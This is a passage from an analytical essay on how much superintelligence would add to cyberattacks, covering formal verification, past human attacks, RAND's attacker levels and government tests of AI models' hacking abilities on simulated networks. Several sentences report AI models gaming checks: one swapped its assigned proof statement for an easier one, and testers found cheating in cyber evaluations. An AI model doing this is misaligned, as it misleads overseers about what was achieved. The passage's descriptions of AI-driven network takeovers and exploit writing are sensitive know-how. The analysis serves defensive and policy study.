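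For some versions of seL4, later proofs also show that one application can't change another's data or learn its secrets without permission, and that the compiled machine code matches the C code. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the engineers still assume: that the assembly code is correct, that about 1,200 lines of start-up code work, that nobody has tampered with the hardware, and that no device writes over the kernel's memory. The secrecy proof doesn't cover information that leaks through timing.

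Writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. Proving it correct took about 20, including 9 spent on tools and methods. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* puts the proof at 200,000 lines. Verification found 144 defects in the C code, after earlier testing and use had found 16. Later changes can also require a lot of proof work. One new feature changed less than 5 percent of the code but took about another person-year to prove, because it broke conditions that the rest of the kernel relied on.

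### Attempts to break verified software

The seL4 developers report no defects in their verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use, during which they found defects in every category of unverified code, including the start-up code and the versions for several processors. This is the developers' own count, but outsiders have found the same pattern in other verified software.

In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers with Csmith, a program that writes random C code, compiles it with several compilers and looks for results that disagree. They reported more than 325 bugs. In six years of processor time, they found no bugs in the central stages of the CompCert compiler, which have a correctness proof, but did find some in its unverified parts. One involved a number too large for its 16-bit field in a machine instruction. CompCert's model of the processor had no limit on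 the number because its developers expected the next tool in the chain to catch the error.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes that keep data consistent across several servers. They found 16 bugs: 11 in the code connecting verified parts to the network and disk, three in the verification tools and two in specifications. In more than eight months they found none in the verified protocols, but an attacker could have exploited the unverified code instead. In one system, the code that packaged requests didn't check for line breaks, so a user could insert one and add a second command after it.

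An AI attacker reached the same boundary in April 2026. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip, a file-compression library whose code and proofs are both written in the language Lean. Its main theorem guarantees that decompressing a compressed file returns the original data. The tester removed the proofs and gave the code to an agent running the AI model Claude, which ran more than 105 million trials with malformed inputs. The agent found no memory flaw in the verified code, but it found one in the software that runs every Lean program. It also found that a 156-byte file could crash the library's unverified archive reader.

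If those trials had been random draws, they would have shown with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about one input in 35 million causes a memory error. But an attacker who can work out which inputs cause errors could still exploit them, however rare they are. A proof covers every input, including those that only a superintelligent system would think of.

Cryptographic libraries provide a longer record. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) reviews two that he helped build. One, HACL*, has 245,000 lines of verified source code, and Firefox and Linux include code generated from it. In nine years, its developers found mistakes in the specifications twice, but users more often found bugs in 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. In the newer library, libcrux, a mistake in unverified code for certain processors caused the same input to produce different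 keys on different machines.

Unlike these tests, trials run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, had people try to take over working machines. The trials were part of its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS), which ran from 2012 to 2017. Engineers rebuilt software for a small quadcopter and for Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. A red team (hackers who attack a system to test it) had easily taken over the original quadcopter but failed against the rebuilt one, even with six weeks and the source code. On the helicopter, the red team started with full control of the camera's software but couldn't reach the flight controls, because seL4 kept the two separate. The program verified only selected parts of each aircraft's software, so the results also suggest that a few well-placed proofs can protect a good deal of unverified code. But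 the red team consisted of human professionals with limited time, so its failure doesn't show that a stronger attacker would find no way around the proofs.

### Buterin's secure core

In his 2026 essay, Buterin explains how AI could help people write software without flaws, a possibility he had raised in his reply to *AI 2027*. AI would write fast code together with a proof that the code behaves like a simpler version that people can read. A computer can check the proof, so users would need to check only the statement being proved.

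Buterin expects only a small, secure core of software to reach this standard, with a large, insecure edge around it. Edge programs would run in sandboxes that confine them to the permissions they need, and the core would enforce those limits. He would put operating-system kernels, Ethereum and some hardware in the core. He thinks verification works best where the goal is much simpler than the program. One of his examples is a STARK, a cryptographic proof that a computation was done correctly. The software is intricate, but its main requirement is just that nobody should be able to pass off a wrong result without breaking the underlying hash function.

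The separation does not protect data that a compromised program is allowed to access. A mail program at the edge must be able to read its user's mail, so an attacker who takes it over can read the mail too. The core can still keep that attacker away from the user's savings, as long as the mail program had no permission to access them.

Buterin concedes that proofs have often failed to give the security people expected. He cites the faults in CompCert and libcrux, and an older case in which the weakness followed from the proof itself. In 1979 Michael Rabin proposed a cipher and proved that anyone able to read its messages could also factor a certain large number into primes, which nobody knew how to do efficiently. Ronald Rivest pointed out that an attacker who got the owner to decrypt a few chosen texts could use the results to find the factors, and so the key. Rabin's theorem was true, but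 it didn't cover attackers who could obtain decryptions.

Buterin thinks the general difficulty is that a computer can compare a program with a written statement but not with what its users want. He recommends describing the same intention in several ways and checking that the descriptions agree. This would catch many slips, but not a mistake that everyone makes. He admits that ten implementations of Ethereum could be provably equivalent and share one fatal flaw.

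### What AI has done to the cost of proofs

Buterin's plan depends on proofs that take little effort to write, and in 2026 several groups reported large reductions in that effort. One group, He and colleagues, trained language models to propose one proof step at a time and used conventional tools to repair bad steps and discard hopeless ones. Their system proved up to 77.6 percent of the theorems in a test set drawn from seL4, where an earlier system had proved 88 of 1,077, or about 8 percent. When experts worked with the new system, their proof-writing effort fell by 71.1 percent on average. If the same reduction applied to all 11 person-years of proof specific to seL4, about 3 would remain.

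*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports a still cheaper result. Its system, CryptoProver, produced the internal specifications and proofs for production cryptographic code in 11.4 hours, for $466.99 in recorded charges. People decided what the code should do by supplying the contracts (statements of what each function must achieve), and they also supplied a library of trusted facts. The proofs did not cover the faster versions of the code written for particular processors.

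In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), AI agents wrote and verified security software, including code for encrypted web connections. An automatic prover checked 49,280 conditions, and Philipp estimates that human supervision cost 20 to 40 times less than in comparable work by hand. For most of the code, though, the proofs rule out only errors such as overflows. Ordinary tests, trials with other software or human review found some defects that the prover had missed.

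These savings apply mostly to finding proofs, which suits AI because a computer can check each answer. Checking matters even more if nobody trusts the AI. Demski had objected to Buterin that misaligned systems might produce poor defenses on purpose. A hostile system could refuse to write a proof, but it couldn't get an invalid one past a sound checker, and the checker can be a small program that people understand. The system could still prove something other than what people asked for. One of the models Buterin used swapped its assigned statement for an easier one. CryptoProver's developers added eight automatic checks against such tricks, including one that detects old proofs copied from the project's history.

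### Ways around a proof

A superintelligent attacker facing verified software would look for a false assumption behind the proof. It might find a case the specification omits, as Rivest did with Rabin's cipher. AI can also help defenders look for such cases, but no calculation can show that they have found every one, because some of the requirements exist only in people's minds.

Attackers can also exploit hardware. The seL4 proof does not cover Rowhammer or Spectre. With suitable equipment, someone a few meters away may be able to recover a key from the electrical signals a chip gives off as it encrypts. Engineers can extend their models to include a known effect, but they need physical experiments to check whether the model matches the chip. A superintelligent system could therefore keep an advantage over weaker attackers in finding unknown effects, even when the code is perfectly verified.

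Attackers have a simpler route through people with legitimate access. If a caller persuades a payments clerk to send money she is authorized to send, a verified kernel will carry out the instruction correctly. Defenders can require a second signature or cap the amount, but those are organizational decisions, and a proof can only show that the software enforces them.

On most systems, an attacker doesn't need to try any of this, because hardly any of the software is verified. The Linux kernel has roughly 40 million lines, compared with seL4's 10,000. At seL4's original rate, verifying Linux would take about 92,000 person-years, and even a fortyfold saving would leave 2,300. The real figure would probably be higher, because each new feature can break conditions proved for the others, and nobody has written down everything that Linux should do. This is a good reason to verify a small core instead,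 as Buterin proposes.

Verified code is spreading in places where a small component protects a great deal. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports proofs for parts of SymCrypt, a widely used cryptographic library, but the proofs did not cover the interface to programs written in C. In the seL4 (2026) summit abstracts, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre describes products built on the seL4 kernel, and June Andronick reports that a draft European standard for operating systems now includes formal verification. At the same meeting, Anjana Rajan of the company Atalanta warned that a whole system can remain unpredictable even when every component behaves as proven.

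Greater intelligence therefore helps an attacker only up to a point against some targets, but few present systems are among them. One example would be a satellite controller that runs on seL4, accepts only authenticated commands and has a correct specification. Barring a flaw in the cryptography, a superintelligent attacker would have to go through the chip, an unverified driver or the ground crew. If those held, it would do no better than an aggressive attacker. On an ordinary office computer, it could start by attacking the web browser.

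## The record of human attackers

Human attackers differ widely in skill. Some release borrowed code and wait to see where it spreads, while others spend years on a single target. Their past attacks on real, defended networks are therefore some evidence of how much an attacker gains from being more skilled and how much from trying more often.

### Slammer and NotPetya

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. On January 25, 2003, a worm known as Slammer began to spread among computers running Microsoft's SQL Server database software. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the worm infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90 percent of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. At first the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*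 (2003), by the same researchers. At that rate one infected machine would have become 75,000 in under two and a half minutes, but the spread slowed because the copies soon clogged the networks they were using.

Slammer spread with almost no decision-making. It was 376 bytes long, little more than two text messages, and each copy sent itself to random addresses without checking whether a vulnerable machine was there. Within about three minutes, the copies were trying more than 55 million addresses a second. At that rate, they would try each of the internet's roughly 4.3 billion possible addresses about once every 78 seconds on average.

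The Slammer worm's author was not especially careful. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* notes that some of the code came from a published exploit. The author also made two mistakes in the formula for picking addresses, so any single copy would skip large parts of the internet. These mistakes hardly slowed the worm, because thousands of copies started from different points and together covered what each one missed.

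Microsoft had released a patch six months before Slammer spread. The worm carried no destructive code, but its traffic alone disrupted cash machines and an emergency call center and led to canceled flights. The consultancy mi2g estimated the lost productivity at $950 million to $1.2 billion over five days, though nobody had good data for this. Many administrators blocked the traffic within an hour, which relieved their networks but came too late to prevent the infections.

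NotPetya did far more damage. It began to spread on June 27, 2017, through a corrupted update to an accounting program popular in Ukraine, and it brought down a large Ukrainian bank's network in 45 seconds. It also hit the Danish shipping company Maersk, as WIRED's *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018) describes. Maersk recovered thanks to a single backup in Ghana, which, according to SmarterMSP, had gone offline in a power cut before the attack. Estimates of the worldwide cost run as high as $10 billion, according to CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks*.

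NotPetya also exploited a flaw that Microsoft had patched in March 2017. Patching most of a network was not enough, because the program took passwords from unpatched computers and used them to infect patched ones. Law and Cyber's *NotPetya* points out that a single unpatched machine could therefore expose a whole company.

NotPetya is only a partial example of what unskilled attackers can do. American prosecutors have charged six Russian military intelligence officers over it and other attacks, and getting into the accounting company took some skill. NotPetya's main exploit, EternalBlue, came from the US National Security Agency, and unknown people leaked it in April 2017. Once released, NotPetya spread without distinguishing between victims, and hit the Russian state oil company Rosneft. The agency's experts had done the hardest work, and a different attacker used their exploit to cause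 damage around the world only ten weeks after the leak.

### Stuxnet, FORCEDENTRY and XZ Utils

Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant whose control network had no connection to the internet. Someone had to carry the program inside, and Yahoo News reported in 2019 that Dutch intelligence had recruited an engineer who helped. Stuxnet used four zero-days in Windows. Its developers, widely believed to be American and Israeli agencies, also knew the plant's equipment in detail. The program ran centrifuges at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings, and it did not interfere with industrial controllers that had a different setup. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges.

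The security company Symantec estimated that writing Stuxnet would have taken five to ten core developers about six months, plus testers and managers. It later found signs that the project had begun by 2005. The operation also needed spies and people who understood centrifuges, so the full team was certainly larger. A small Belarusian antivirus company discovered Stuxnet in June 2010, after a customer's computers in Iran kept restarting. By September, Stuxnet had spread to about 100,000 machines, nearly all of no interest to the attackers.

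FORCEDENTRY is an exploit that the Israeli company NSO Group used to install its Pegasus spyware on iPhones. It worked on phones with up-to-date software, and the owner didn't have to open or click on anything. The weakness was a familiar kind of memory error in code that decodes images. To exploit it, NSO's engineers used a much less familiar technique, building a small working computer in the phone's memory out of an image format's operations for combining pixels. Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, ranked it among the most technically sophisticated exploits they had seen.

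Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found FORCEDENTRY while examining a Saudi activist's phone. Apple released a patch in September 2021, six days after receiving the group's report. By then the exploit had been in use for at least seven months. NSO had several hundred employees, but outsiders don't know how many of them worked on it or for how long. Reuters later reported that a smaller Israeli firm, QuaDream, had exploited many of the same weaknesses at about the same time, which would mean that at least two companies were capable of such an attack.

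The XZ Utils backdoor took patience more than anything else. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to the project in 2021. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that its maintainer was too slow, and he gradually gave Jia Tan more control. In February 2024, after more than two years of mostly useful work, Jia Tan released a version containing the backdoor. The backdoor would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on affected systems through the remote-login service that administrators use on most of the world's servers. In March, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking half a second too long and traced the delay to the backdoor. It had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but not the stable versions that most servers run. Nobody has publicly identified the attacker, who may have been one person or a team.

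Volume could not have replaced skill in the first two cases. More copies of Slammer would not have given anyone control of the centrifuges at Natanz, and a million fake messages won't compromise the phone of someone who ignores them. The XZ Utils case is less clear, because a moderately capable system could also do two years of useful programming under a false name, and its owner could run the same scheme against hundreds of projects at once.

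High-volume attacks sometimes reach well-guarded places by luck. In January 2003, the Slammer worm got into the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio through a contractor's connection that bypassed the firewall, and it disabled a safety display for nearly five hours. The reactor was already shut down for repairs. The worm could only send out more copies of itself, as it did everywhere else.

### How most breaches begin

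Most intrusions do not resemble Stuxnet. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries. Among breaches not caused by employees' own errors or misuse, attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31 percent, by phishing in 16 percent and by abusing login details in 13 percent. In another 6 percent they used pretexting, which means winning a victim's trust with an invented story.

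This was the first year that exploiting vulnerabilities topped Verizon's list. Its share rose from 20 percent the year before. Abuse of login details had led until then, but Security Point Break (2026) notes that it declined partly because Verizon now counts pretexting separately.

CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers attribute the increase in exploitation mainly to organizations being unable to keep up with patching, so it may not mean that attackers have become more skillful. The American government keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting. In 2025, organizations completely fixed only 26 percent of the listed vulnerabilities they had, down from 38 percent a year earlier, and the median fix took 43 days. Patching even at that pace would have been fast enough to stop Slammer. Among Verizon's observations of malware that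 attackers had developed with AI, less than 2.5 percent involved a technique with at most one known earlier example.

Many attacks succeed because of the defender's mistakes. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts rated the ways someone might steal an AI company's research secrets. They judged several feasible even for amateurs, including using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems and tricking employees. Greater intelligence would add little against a target already open to such methods.

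### RAND's five levels of attacker

Some security planners already put the most capable states in a separate class. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report on protecting AI models from theft, divides attackers into five levels. For each of 38 attack methods, the researchers consulted experts on how likely a single operation by an attacker at each level was to succeed. They assumed the target was an average technology company that had whatever defense the method was meant to overcome. The table gives the results for three methods.

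| Level | Resources, up to | Exploit a flaw that has a patch | Find and exploit a zero-day | Get into a network with no outside connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | 1 person, several days, $1,000 | 40–60% | 0–20% | 0–20% |
| 2. Professional opportunists | 1 person, several weeks, $10,000 | 60–80% | 20–40% | 0–20% |
| 3. Criminal syndicates and insiders | 10 people, several months, $1 million | 60–80% | 60–80% | 20–40% |
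| 4. Standard operations by leading states | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Over 80% | Over 80% | 20–40% |
| 5. Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Over 80% | Over 80% | 60–80% |

RAND's definition of the top level includes expertise "years ahead" of what is publicly known. Even the most capable states carry out only a handful of operations at this level, but they can run more than a hundred a year at the fourth level. The gap between amateurs' and top states' chances of success is smallest for flaws that have patches and largest for zero-days, though criminal syndicates also have a good chance with zero-days. Only attackers at the top level have a better than even chance against an isolated network, the kind of target Stuxnet reached.

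These levels don't establish a difference in kind. RAND describes them as thresholds on a continuum. Resources also rise with skill, and a top-level operation can cost a million times as much as an amateur's, so the table can't show how much of its success comes from better hackers and how much from more money. The lowest score covers chances from zero to 20 percent, so it doesn't separate amateurs who would get in if they kept trying from those who never would.

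Nine of the 38 methods have the lowest score at the first three levels and a higher one at the fourth or fifth, although RAND's text gives the number as eight. Only three of the nine are mainly technical: planting backdoors in security products, reconstructing an AI model from its answers, and side-channel attacks. The other six involve physical break-ins, armed force, or placing agents in an organization and pressuring it. Much of a top state's advantage therefore comes from its power rather than its hacking skill.

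The experts also agreed much less about the top two levels than about the lower three. They disagreed most about side-channel attacks and access to large numbers of zero-days.

### Damage and difficulty

High-volume attacks have caused the widest damage in this record, while skilled attackers have reached the best-protected targets. John Halstead of the Centre for the Governance of AI told Transformer, for its article *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, that NotPetya may be the most expensive cyberattack in history, and that other very large attacks usually cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Stuxnet, by contrast, ruined equipment at one plant, and the investigators who exposed FORCEDENTRY identified only a few victims.

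The skilled attackers had reasons to keep their attacks narrow. They wanted particular targets, and every additional victim made discovery more likely. Later versions of Stuxnet spread more aggressively than the first, which helps explain how a copy reached the computer that led to its discovery. An attacker who loses everything once a defender notices can risk only a few attempts, as in the earlier formula for getting in before detection.

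Skilled people are also scarce. Few engineers could have built FORCEDENTRY, and those who did couldn't attack anything else while they worked on it. By Karnofsky's argument from numbers, an AI that only equaled those engineers could run in thousands of copies, each preparing a difficult attack on a different target. Among the attacks described here, only NotPetya came close to combining skill with volume, and much of the skill behind it came from other people. Such an AI would still have to avoid detection, which gets harder with more victims because investigators might find the exploit on any of their phones.

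### Extrapolating beyond human attackers

Skilled attackers may be capable of more damage than they have done. In *Cybersecurity and AI*, a guest essay for the Center for AI Safety, Steve Newman argues that restraint by states, more than good defenses, explains why cyberattacks rarely disable infrastructure. He calls this a "cyberattack overhang". His main example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that gained access to American ports, energy systems and water systems, apparently so that it could disrupt them later. A superintelligent system, or a person using one, might not fear retaliation as a government does.

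But states have not always held back. Security Affairs reports that the Russian officers charged over NotPetya also face charges over malware that caused blackouts in Ukraine. In December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers there, and a second attack a year later blacked out part of Kyiv. Power came back within hours both times, partly because staff could operate the switches by hand. This is only modest evidence that skilled attackers face limits even when they do strike, because the Russians may not have been trying to cause as much damage as they could.

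Attacks that nobody has discovered are also missing from the record. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted knew of attacks by top states, and said the vast majority had never become public. The known cases came to light through small slips, such as a computer that kept restarting or a login that took half a second too long. More careful attackers may have left no such clues. But failed attempts that nobody noticed are missing too, so we can't calculate a success rate from the public cases.

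RAND adds that states have developed new kinds of attack years or decades before anyone else discovered them. In a well-documented example from cryptography, IBM researchers designing an encryption standard in the 1970s worked out a way of attacking ciphers called differential cryptanalysis, which the NSA already knew about. Academic researchers published it only around 1990, so for more than a decade a few experts had a method that the rest of the field lacked. This is the best support in the human record for the idea that a superintelligent attacker could use methods nobody else knows. The secret knowledge also helped defenders, because IBM used it to make the standard resistant to the attack.

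Every attacker in the record is human, which is the hardest problem with extrapolating from it. The best hackers have the same kind of brain as amateurs, learn from much the same books and also need sleep. If Yudkowsky is right that human intelligence covers only a narrow part of the possible range, the difference in ability between Slammer's author and NSO's engineers could be small compared with the difference between those engineers and a superintelligent system. Stuxnet would then be a poor guide to what a superintelligent attacker could reach.

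For some methods, though, human attackers are already close to the maximum success rate. RAND's experts gave top-level operations more than an 80 percent chance of success at tricking employees, exploiting zero-days and compromising suppliers, so superintelligence could add less than 20 percentage points there. It would have more room to improve on side-channel attacks and breaking physically protected hardware, where top-level operations have a 40 to 60 percent chance, and on planting backdoors in security products, where they have a 20 to 40 percent chance.

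Even in those areas, we could not extend the trend in RAND's levels to predict what a superintelligent system could do. Each higher level adds people, time and money as well as skill. The next level might have 10,000 people and a $10 billion budget, but its staff would still be human.

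## Tests of AI models at rising levels of capability

Tests of AI models show how an attacker's results change as its ability grows, because researchers can keep the target and the budget fixed and change only the attacker. They can't do this with the record of human attackers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

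AISI built a cyber range, or simulated network, called The Last Ones. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* describes it as a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours.

According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to take over the whole network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results for a later checkpoint (a version saved after further training) and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also covers a second range, Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's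 *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

| Model | The Last Ones, runs finished | Cooling Tower, runs finished |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

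With only ten runs per model, luck has a large effect. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a difference of at least three finished runs would turn up about a quarter of the time. The failures on Cooling Tower are weak evidence of how well the models can attack industrial equipment, because the April version got stuck in the ordinary office computers that came before that equipment.

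Neither range had defenders who responded to attacks, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. The same model might be much less successful where a single alarm can end an intrusion.

### Whether a weaker model catches up

Results at several token budgets matter most for telling a difference in kind from a difference in degree. AISI measures effort in tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. In an earlier paper on the same two ranges, AISI found that each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same number of steps, with no sign of levelling off. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, averaged 1.7 steps on The Last Ones, and Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16.

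Opus 4.6 therefore gained about six steps from ten times the tokens. If it continued at that rate, it would complete all 32 steps with roughly 40 billion tokens. At the price per token in one of AISI's later tests, that would cost about $90,000, less than a tenth of the budget RAND assigns to a criminal syndicate. This extrapolation goes far beyond the data, and it would fail if the range contained even one step that Opus 4.6 couldn't do with any number of tokens.

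An attacker could also spend the money on new attempts. A model with a 5 percent chance of finishing each run would fail ten times in a row 60 percent of the time, so ten failures by Opus 4.6 don't rule out such a chance. A model with that chance would almost certainly finish at least one of a hundred independent runs.

AISI reports that recent models benefit disproportionately from higher token limits, and Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. If a weaker and a stronger attacker both use more tokens, the stronger one may increase its lead. But a difference in kind depends on whether the weaker attacker can reach a fixed result by using more tokens, and nothing published so far shows that it can't do so on The Last Ones.

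### Trend lines

AISI also gives models shorter tasks that each test one or two skills, such as working out how a program functions without its source code. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. With 2.5 million tokens per task, that length was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025.

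In November 2025, the institute estimated that the best models' figure was doubling every 8 months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which is nearly a sixfold increase per year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks that take experts more than eight hours, and succeeded on every attempt.

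Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes almost five doublings, or about 23 months at the February rate, but Mythos Preview came out less than seven months after Sonnet 4.5. The comparison is rough, since Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model at hacking when it was released, and success on six tasks doesn't establish a time horizon. Still, progress looks more like acceleration than steady growth. AISI says it is unclear whether the two models are an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

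The measurement is also close to its limit. The longest task takes 12 hours, and without the token cap the success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a figure. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Some scores may reflect cheating, which AISI found in all of its cyber capability evaluations in July 2026.

If Mythos Preview was a jump in capability, a second company made a similar jump within weeks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 71.4 percent on AISI's expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview and 52.4 percent for GPT-5.4. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research group that tracks AI progress, includes similar results on a range of tests among the sceptics' arguments.

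### Exploits for Firefox

Anthropic's most striking evidence of a jump in capability came from a test of writing exploits. The company asked models to write working exploits for flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Mozilla had fixed the flaws in the next version. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of 250 and gained partial control in another 29.

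Both models worked from the same flaws, so the experiment isolates skill at writing exploits from skill at finding vulnerabilities. The task was easier than attacking a real browser, because the models attacked a stand-in for one part of Firefox without the sandbox that normally confines that part. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's 181 exploits relied on the same two flaws, so they are mostly repeated solutions to two problems.

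Opus 4.6 could already produce a working exploit occasionally, in less than 1 percent of attempts, and Mythos Preview raised the rate to 72 percent. That is a large improvement. But if the older model's chance was 1 in 150 per attempt, an attacker who ran it 450 times would have a 95 percent chance of getting at least one working exploit, and one may be enough. The difference between the models is therefore one of degree, as long as attempts cost little and happen in private.

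The result still matters when an attacker has little time. If a software maker releases a patch on Monday and most customers install it by Wednesday, an attacker who needs hundreds of attempts may finish too late, while one who needs two has most of that time left for the intrusion. More computers could narrow the gap, because attempts can run in parallel.

### Aisle's smaller models

Aisle, a company that sells AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, responded to Anthropic's announcement by claiming that small, cheap models could replicate many of Anthropic's published findings. In one test, all eight models Aisle tried recognized a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as a major discovery. The smallest model used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time.

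Aisle had helped the models a lot by showing them only the function that contained the flaw, often with a hint about what to consider. Anthropic's model had started from a whole program. Aisle acknowledged this difference and argued that a well-designed search system could supply the small models with the right pieces of code.

That might work, but the small models would also have to avoid flagging sound code. When Aisle gave them the patched version of the FreeBSD function, most of those that had recognized the flaw still reported one. If a program has 10,000 functions and a model flags the one vulnerable function along with a fifth of the others, its user gets about 2,000 false alarms for one real flaw. A model that can test the flaws it reports by writing exploits can rule out most of the false alarms without human help, so the Firefox result is relevant to finding flaws as well.

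Anthropic reported that human reviewers agreed with Mythos Preview's severity rating for 89 percent of the 198 vulnerability reports they checked. Schneier complained that the company didn't publish how often the model raised false alarms before anyone selected those reports. Without that rate, outsiders can't tell how much of the result came from the model and how much from the people and tools that filtered its output.

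Aisle's experiment shows that recognizing these flaws required no exceptional intelligence once someone had pointed to the right place, but not that the small models could have found the flaws alone or exploited them. A fair comparison would give both kinds of model the same whole program and the same budget, then count confirmed flaws and false alarms.

### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, is closer to the kind of target on which a stronger attacker should have an advantage. In earlier ranges, the designers planted a series of weaknesses that led to the goal, but Zero Energy has no planted route. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as an enterprise network that went through threat modelling and a security design review.

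Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the network in more detail. It belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and security software runs on the machines. Each model had to gain administrative control of the research section without hints.

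Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on the test. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, even though it had the best result on The Last Ones in The Decoder's comparison. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were under about 78 percent, the chance of 12 successes in a row would be below 5 percent.

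AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A Romanian report, CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, adds that AISI had kept raising its forecasts during the year, but progress was still faster than they predicted.

The two Astra models also worked differently from earlier ones. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its other ranges. This behavior is some evidence that stronger systems do more than repeat familiar methods faster. But the models drew on existing subjects such as cryptography and the internal workings of operating systems, so it isn't evidence of a kind of attack that human experts would fail to recognize.

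A month before the results came out, NCSC chief executive Richard Horne said he expected attacks to rise because AI can find old weaknesses at a new scale. In a speech quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, he said AI had not "invented new ways to attack us". He was describing attacks on real organizations, many of which have neglected their security for years. Zero Energy shows that AI can also get into a carefully designed network, though the network was easier to attack than AISI intended.

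A misconfigured router gave the models direct access to internal systems that they should have had to reach by compromising other machines first. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as calling this an unintended "position of assumed compromise", although the models had no login credentials. AISI had also turned off one group of Windows protections because they didn't work well in the simulation. Security software ran automatically, but no person or AI investigated alarms or shut the models out.

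The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, warned that the results do not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization or evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* also reports him saying that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. A company with a good security team could therefore be safer than Zero Energy, while one with old software and nobody on duty could be much easier to attack.

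### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities, uses two thresholds to try to define in advance when a model becomes a more serious kind of cyber threat. In the 2025 version, a model reaches the High threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do this by automating either whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.

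A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out novel attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

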